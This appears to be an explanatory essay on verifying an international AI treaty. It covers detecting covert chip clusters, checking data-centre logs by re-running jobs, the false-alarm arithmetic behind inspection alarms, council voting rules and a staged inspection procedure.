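Satellites can pick out large data centres by their size, heat and electrical substations, but they cannot show what the chips are computing or easily distinguish a secret AI project from an ordinary data centre or another industry that uses a lot of power. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 would need seven megawatts before cooling. A state might hide them in an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter, which would soon exhaust a limit of 20 inspections a year.

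Sales records can show that a country has bought more chips than it has declared. Even a secret government programme probably got its chips from a traceable supplier at some point. But the records do not include smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records also do not show where undeclared chips are or whether they still work.

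In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow and distributed training may let many small sites work as one large one. A government that looked only for large buildings would miss a training run spread over dozens of ordinary ones.

Whistleblowers can help expose covert projects of any size, because even a secretive project needs engineers, electricians and people to maintain the cooling. The MIRI draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and promises them asylum. These promises are hard to keep for someone who cannot leave the country. A whistleblower may also have misunderstood the project, hold a grudge against an employer or work for a rival's intelligence service.

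Intercepted messages, unlike a photograph of a substation, can reveal what a government intends, but they are also the evidence a government is least willing to show a council. The draft creates a confidential office to receive intelligence, but the office must pass everything to both Washington and Beijing, so an American agency would probably not give it the name of an informant in China.

### Checking a data centre without taking its secrets

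Under both drafts, finding more than 16 H100s at an undeclared site would prove a breach, whatever the chips were computing. The host could cover equipment and switch off screens, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules allow, and inspectors could still count the chips. Finding no chips would prove much less, since the host might have moved them before the inspection.

A declared data centre is harder to check, because its chips are supposed to be there and the dispute is about how the operator uses them. One solution is for the operator to log every job and for a verifier to repeat a random sample on separate computers and compare the results. If the operator secretly trained a new model but logged the work as running a chatbot, the repeated job should give a different result or need much less computing time than the operator logged.

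Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the verifier does not have to repeat everything, because the operator shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a violation. On the MIRI team's figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 278,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it would have to account for just over 96% of those chip-hours to rule out a banned run.

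If false entries made up 4% of the log, re-running 75 randomly chosen jobs would find at least one about 95% of the time. This assumes that all jobs are the same length and that a re-run always exposes a false entry. A state could make detection harder by spreading the secret run over ten such data centres. False entries would then make up only 0.4% of each log, and the verifier would need roughly ten times as many checks in total.

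Re-running a job requires the operator's code, data and often the model itself. No government would send these to a rival, so the re-run would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. The inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and they expect most verification methods to need years more research.

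Less intrusive checks give inspectors less information about what chips are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Power readings also require no access to the code, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could reliably identify training that a well-resourced state was trying to disguise.

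Another method is to make large-scale training impractical by limiting communication between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but restrict the connections between groups. The data centre could still serve its customers, and the inspectors would not need to see any code.

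Once a trusted facility existed, re-running could therefore expose a false log at a declared site fairly well, but it would be little help with a hidden site, because inspectors would have no log to check.

### Why most alarms could be false

A fairly accurate warning system could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose intelligence agencies have flagged 1,000 sites for a closer look, and 20 of them (2%) hide a covert training run. The closer look leads to a correct alarm at 80% of those 20 sites and a false alarm at 5% of the other 980.

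| | Sites | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a covert run | 20 | 16 |
| Innocent | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are true, or about one in four. The test is reasonably accurate, but there are so many innocent sites that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is, which nobody would know. If cheating were taking place at 20% of the sites, 80% of alarms would be correct, but if it were taking place at only 0.2%, about 3% would be.

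With 20 inspections a year, it would take more than three years to visit all 65 sites if they were in one country. Inspectors who chose 20 sites at random would find about five covert runs in the first year and disturb about 15 innocent operators. That success rate might be acceptable for inspections that protected the host's secrets, but it would be far too low to justify an air strike.

A second, independent test would make the alarms much more reliable. If it were as accurate as the first, it would leave about 13 true alarms and two or three false ones, so roughly 84% would be true. But it would also clear three of the 16 guilty sites that the first test had caught, bringing the total missed to about seven of the 20 covert runs.

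The two tests must be independent for this to work. A hot building probably also uses a lot of electricity, so satellite heat readings and power data can both be wrong about the same factory. A gap in the sales records and an engineer's testimony are much less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### How the voting rule changes the odds

Even with good evidence, an inspection request fails if the council does not approve it. Suppose a council has ten members, each of whom would support a justified request with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If only eight votes were required, the request would pass about 93% of the time.

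Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow as other powerful states join, and consensus would get harder with each new member. If each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, two members would both agree 81% of the time, and five would all agree 59% of the time.

The eight-vote rule would still stop most weak requests. If each member had a 50% chance of supporting a weak request, eight or more would support it only about 5% of the time. Requiring consensus would reduce that to 0.1%, but the change would block far more justified inspections than unjustified ones.

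All these figures assume that each member decides independently, but governments often vote with their allies. Suppose three of the ten always vote together and, as a group, support a justified request with probability 0.9. The chance of consensus rises to 43%, because fewer separate decisions can go wrong. The chance of reaching eight votes falls to 88%, because the other seven members cannot reach eight without the group.

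The effect is much worse if the three are close allies of the accused and always protect it, because they can block every request under either rule, however good the evidence. The probability of 0.9 is also far too high for a suspect that votes on its own case. In MIRI's original council of two, the accuser would support its own request, so the accused alone would decide the outcome.

### A staged design

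These results support requiring less evidence for a question than for an inspection. Even if only one alarm in four is true, a government should be able to ask about it, because a mistaken question takes some officials a few days' work. A mistaken inspection may expose a company's secrets or a military site.

An agreement could work in three steps:

1. Any state can demand an explanation and start talks alone, giving a brief reason for its suspicion. The other state must reply within 48 hours.
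2. While they talk, the accused state must keep its computer logs and leave its chips where they are. Observers may watch the exits. These duties end after ten days unless the case goes further.
3. Inspectors enter if a second, independent kind of evidence supports the suspicion and eight of ten council members agree. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

The deadlines are only suggestions. The first step is close to what the MIRI draft contains, but with a shorter deadline and an explicit duty to talk. The main change is at the third step, where the suspected party loses its veto.

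An accused state might try to stop the process by answering every question without supplying anything useful. The rules could treat a missing or evasive answer as a reason to proceed, but they should not count it as the second piece of evidence. Governments have many reasons for secrecy, so a refusal does little to show whether a site houses a covert training run or a codebreaking centre.

A treaty between only the United States and China could not use a vote of ten. The two governments could appoint a panel from other countries, but each would worry that the panel favoured the other. A quota might be simpler. Each side could carry out a few inspections a year that the other had no right to refuse, so each would have to choose its targets carefully.

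Six such inspections, chosen at random from the 65 alarms in the example, would have about an 83% chance of including at least one site doing covert training. Choosing sites with two kinds of evidence of it would improve the odds considerably. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections could become a quota of this kind if the council no longer had to approve each inspection.

#### Delay and destroyed evidence

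The best argument against starting with talks is that they warn the suspected state. Its engineers could copy a model onto a few portable drives and erase the logs long before inspectors arrived. Searching cars at the gate would not stop them from sending the files over a network, and a duty to preserve evidence would do little to restrain a government that is already breaking the treaty.

Thousands of chips are much harder to remove than a model file. They come in heavy racks with cables and cooling equipment, and observers or a satellite would notice the lorries needed to move them. Ten days might still be enough to clear a site with a hundred chips, but the chips would remain in the sales records. The staged design is therefore better at finding hidden hardware than at recovering the model trained on it.

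An emergency exception would help by letting an accuser that already has two independent kinds of evidence go straight to the council, which would have to vote within, say, 12 hours. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could cross the limit in three hours, too quickly for any consultation procedure or even an immediate inspection to stop it. Preventing that requires continuous monitoring of chips.

#### Inspections as cover for espionage

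A rival could also use repeated requests to gather intelligence. It would learn a lot about another country's data centres from twenty visits a year, even if each had an honest justification. Inspectors would see how operators arranged and protected their equipment, and the host's objections might reveal which buildings it cared about most.

The prospect of protective actions gives states another reason to resist inspections. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips into fewer places partly because other governments could then disable them more easily. Admitting inspectors would show a possible attacker where to aim, so a state's defence ministry would probably object to visits even if the state had nothing to hide.

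Neither draft penalises a state for abusive requests. The yearly limit of 20 restrains the number of requests, but one state could use them all and leave none for a country with a better case. A treaty could give each accuser a smaller allowance and require new evidence before a second request about the same site. It could also keep the accuser's citizens off the inspection team, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and limit the first visit to counting chips.

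These rules would make espionage less rewarding but would not eliminate it. A government might accept the remaining risk if it thinks its rivals are close to building something catastrophic, but probably not if it mainly wants to protect its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement gradually, with secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs long before inspections. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 belongs to those early stages.
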